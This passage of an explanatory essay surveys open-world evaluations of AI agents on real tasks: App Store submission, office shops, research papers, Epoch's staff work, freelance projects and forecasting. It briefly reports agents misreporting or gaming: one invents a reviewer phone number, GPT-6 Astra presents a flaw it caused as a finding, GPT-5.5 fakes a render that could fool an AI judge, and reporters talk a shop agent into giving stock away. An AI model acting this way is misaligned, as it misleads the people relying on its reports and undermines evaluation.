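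A rough estimate of the slope from OpenAI's figures treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of their limits, and fits a logistic curve to the two success rates for each month. On this estimate, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would be a doubling every 19 months.

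The table shows what different slopes would imply, if the gap is 33-fold now and METR's trend continues.

| Doubling time on real tasks | Gap after one year | Time for real tasks to reach today's benchmark level |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (same as METR's trend) | 33-fold | 1.5 years |
| 5 months (OpenAI's tasks at 50% success) | 63-fold | 2 years |
| 7.2 months (half as fast as METR's trend) | 105-fold | 3 years |
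| 19 months (OpenAI's tasks at 80% success) | 215-fold | 8 years |

The estimates for OpenAI are crude, because each curve is fitted to two points and the horizon at 80% success lies far below both. The October estimate does agree with Naam's figure of 16 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

The two slopes differ because agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing a substantial share of short ones. If most of the short tasks they fail are impossible, the 80% horizon will stay low however good the models become, and the 50% horizon is the better guide. If the failures come from kinds of work that agents still do badly, the slow growth of the 80% horizon is real, and it matters wherever people cannot easily catch a failure. For example, a researcher who reads every result can use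 an agent that succeeds half the time, but a shopkeeper cannot leave that agent in charge of the stock.

Other evidence about the slope is also mixed. METR's comparison of domains found similar growth rates, and Greenblatt saw no sign in the spring that the gap inside companies was growing quickly. But he thought models' judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He suspected judgement comes mostly from the broad first stage of training, where progress may be two or three times slower than AI progress overall, except in subjects where models get a lot of practice with marked answers. If he is right, the gap should widen most for work that depends on judgement.

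Company records cannot establish the slope of the trend for messy tasks while researchers give models different ones each month. Measuring it would require giving successive models the same tasks and having people judge the results, which is slow and expensive.

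## Long tasks in real settings: apps, shops and research

Several groups have started running slow, expensive tests of this kind. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and 15 colleagues call them *open-world evaluations* in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Each uses one or a few long tasks in real settings, and people judge the outcome mainly by reading what the AI did.

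Kapoor and his colleagues distrust benchmarks because a benchmark task needs an exact specification and an automatic way to mark the result, and any task that has both is also easy to train on. Companies' training tasks have come to look much like the tests, so a rising score may show only that models have been trained on that type of task.

Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. An agent may fail a task only because it can't pass a website's check that it is human. Benchmarks can also miss what models could do with a large budget, because spending $20,000 on each of a hundred tasks would be too expensive. The Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system, though users complained that it failed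 on the simplest practice program.

Kapoor and his colleagues give five criteria for an open-world evaluation and treat none of them as decisive:

- The agent works in the real world and not in a sealed test environment.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is only one task, or a small number.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle.
- The evaluators study the record of what the agent did and do not rely on one average score.

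The obvious weakness is the tiny sample. An agent that fails 95% of the time can still pass a single test, and luck can easily decide which of two agents looks better. The records can also be too long for anyone to read in full. One success is enough to show that a machine can do something, which is what matters for the strong encoding objection, but it is weak evidence of how often the machine will do it.

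### An app and its paperwork

The same researchers run CRUX, a project that aims to carry out open-world evaluations regularly. In its first test, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to write an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team asked for a simple app because it was more interested in the submission process, which required the agent to obtain signing certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and satisfy reviewers it could not see.

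The agent wrote an app for breathing exercises and submitted it in 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it. The whole task cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent most of the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

The agent could not find the login details the team had given it, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers when it should have asked for the real one. Apple approved the app anyway, so a benchmark that checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed the fake number.

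The task was open-ended in that Apple could object to anything. But thousands of developers have followed the same procedure and written about it, and success is easy to check because the app either appears in the store or doesn't. The result is good evidence that an agent can complete a long official process, but weaker evidence about work that has no set procedure.

### Shops run by Claude

Running a shop has no such procedure. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent, which they nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers for several weeks. It lost money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts.

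One of the discounts was for Anthropic's staff, who made up nearly all of Claudius's customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced it would stop the discounts, then brought them back within days. It had the relevant facts but failed to act on them, much like Dennett's first robot, which had the information that the bomb was on the wagon.

Anthropic then tried newer models in several locations and reported a profit every week. But when it invited Wall Street Journal reporters to look for weaknesses, they talked the agent into giving all its products away. The Go program KataGo was vulnerable in the same way, but a shop is more exposed because anyone can walk in and a successful trick costs money.

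Weekly profits from a small office shop already count against the strong encoding objection, since nobody gave the agent a complete description of its customers. These profits do not show that the agent could manage a larger business. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* describes a harder trial that Andon Labs has begun. Another Claude-based agent, Luna, has a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where it hires people, chooses the products and designs the brand. It will take months to learn whether some of those decisions were right.

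Claudius and Luna each started with a shop. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing in November 2026, described a test in which the model also had to choose the business. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter, told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch something that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes' work a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and drafted prices and a marketing plan.

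Jaeger argued that an algorithm cannot turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. Fable did some version of this, although Mollick set the aim of making money. Whether Fable did it well depends on whether anyone pays for the service, and a trial around the model's launch could not show that.

### Two research papers

AI research is another open-ended job, and AI companies badly want to automate it. Some developers have tested their systems by submitting AI-written papers to conferences where reviewers do not know who wrote them. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have six cooperating agents produce a paper from start to finish. Three failed partway through. The fourth produced a paper accepted by a new venue that required AI systems as first authors.

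A paper's acceptance is a noisy measure of its quality. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

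In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, and gave an agent the main question of each paper. The two groups then reviewed the agent's work as they would any other submission. The agent could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

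One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for experiments, and full access to the internet.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personalities scored 2 and the one on distribution shift scored 1. Kirgis and colleagues studied the agents' records and identified five kinds of failure:

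1. **Poor judgement of what is publishable.** The agents tested good ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as substantial findings.
2. **Uncreative responses to criticism.** AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding qualifications to their claims instead of designing better experiments.
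3. **Failure to start again.** The agent working on distribution shift tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then spent the remaining days arguing that no good method of the kind existed.
4. **Poor sense of time and money.** Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
5. **Drift from instructions.** Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

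The agents did much better on the practical work. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the authors. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected technical errors that the agents could not resolve. The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' early ones, and the authors found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better.

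The agents could not recover when those ideas failed, possibly because published papers rarely describe abandoned approaches. A model that learns research from these papers would get few examples of recovery, as the taxi networks did when they were trained on the shortest routes.

The design leaves room for bias. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the records. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed.

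Bias probably does not explain the verdicts. Compliance with a page limit can be checked objectively, and the set-up's built-in AI reviewer, which had no rival paper of its own, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The AI reviewer's rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same result.

The team repeated the question about distribution shift with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software. The agent again produced no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left.

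Two questions are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model of the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. The study is therefore good evidence of what agents found hard in mid-2026, but a poor guide to how long they will find it hard.

### Office work at Epoch AI

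Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested more recent models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI agents three of his tasks, and they failed all three. By October the group had a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

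In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked AI work on each task against a list of criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work that required judgement. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. A person who knew the purpose of the experiment would probably have suspected the set-up first.

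Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on this real work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

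An AI can score 82% and still produce few acceptable reports. Suppose a report has to meet ten criteria to be acceptable, and an AI has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per criterion, about one report in 75 meets all ten. At 82% it is one in seven, at 95% three in five, and at 99% nine in ten. Steady improvement can therefore produce almost no usable work for a long time and then a lot of it quickly.

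Hong and colleagues have already removed one simple task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this work.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index applies an all-or-nothing standard to a much larger sample. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the sample contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project.

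People compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% less than a year later, when Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 projects.

Some of the rise came from a better set-up, which gave the newer models more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. But the model also made a large difference, since Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% and GPT-5.5 only 6.3% with the improved set-up. Even Fable 5 often fell short on details. It redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models did, but the prongs that hold the stone looked careless up close.

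The index's makers also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. They adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, then used it to judge two newer models.

| Automation rate | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but greatly exaggerated the improvement. One project shows how that can happen. A client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and AI agents are still bad at using 3D software.

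This is a serious obstacle to training on open-ended work, because a model trained with a judge that accepts the bathroom picture would learn to fake more pictures. Better judges could remove it. Progress in using software would help models with the projects themselves, and it might also make them better judges.

The models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project increased. An expert can quickly transcribe some music that an AI cannot, while an AI may finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon therefore means little for this mixture of work, even if it describes software tasks well.

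The projects are still more closed than most jobs. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole profession. For these projects, a client has already decided what she wants and gathered the files. An architect with her own practice also has to find the client and notice when the client asks for the wrong thing.

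### Forecasting real events

Forecasting questions are unusual because they concern open-ended events but have fixed answers that can be checked. Something nobody listed in advance can always affect an election, a war or a product launch. But a question such as whether a company will release a product by the end of June has a fixed set of answers, and anyone can check which is right when the date comes.

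Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The models were ahead of the general public and had been catching up with the superforecasters. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this comparison probably understates what AI can now do.

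Such scores show that a machine can do well when it has a fixed question and a checkable answer, even if the world is changing and much of the relevant information is hidden. They also count against the claim that a machine needs a complete encoding of a situation to cope with it. A forecaster can estimate whether a product will be late by looking at how often similar products were late and adjusting for what is known about this one, without listing everything that might delay it.

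Forecasting has no simulator, though, and it can take months to learn whether a forecast was right. Developers can avoid the wait by training a model on past questions, as long as its earlier training did not include the answers. Training it to think of the questions is harder. For example, a shopkeeper might get an excellent forecast of whether sales will rise next month but not think to ask whether her landlord is about to sell the building.

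### Whether faster AI research would be enough

People who expect rapid progress reply to these results that AI does not have to learn open-ended work directly if it can speed up the research that improves AI. Much of that research can be checked, for example by measuring whether a new training method reaches a given score with less computing. They expect faster research to produce better general models, which might handle shops and research papers without special training for them.

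There is evidence for each part of this argument. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent adjust the training of a small language model in five-minute experiments, and in two days the agent cut the training time needed to reach a set standard by 11%. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. General progress also seems to extend to open-ended work, since successive models have improved at freelance projects and Epoch's tasks.

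Anthropic has pointed to another sign, Claude's rising success in open-ended coding sessions, as judged by a language model. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge was accurate for older models but scored newer ones much too high, so a rising score from such a judge may exaggerate the trend. Coding sessions may be easier to judge than bathrooms, but Anthropic's figure would be more convincing if people had checked a sample from each period.

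The main counter-argument is that the slowest step limits the whole job, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job if that share is 10 times faster | Whole job if it is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
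| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 9.2 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 50 times faster |

If choosing questions and interpreting results take half of a researcher's time, doing the engineering instantly would at most double her speed. Scarce computing power or experiments that take a fixed time to run could also limit her speed.

The formula assumes that researchers keep working in the same way, but they may not. Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas and can test only two. Her success depends heavily on choosing the right two. If each test takes a tenth of the work, she can try all 20 and needs much less judgement. Easier engineering can replace judgement in this way when each test gives a clear result and she has enough computing power to run them all.

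The two rejected papers suggest that the replacement is not automatic. Those agents could run experiments quickly and had money left for more, but they gave up good ideas after small tests and never returned to them. An agent that could better judge when a test is large enough would have got more from the same budget. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The results should show whether general progress is improving that judgement.
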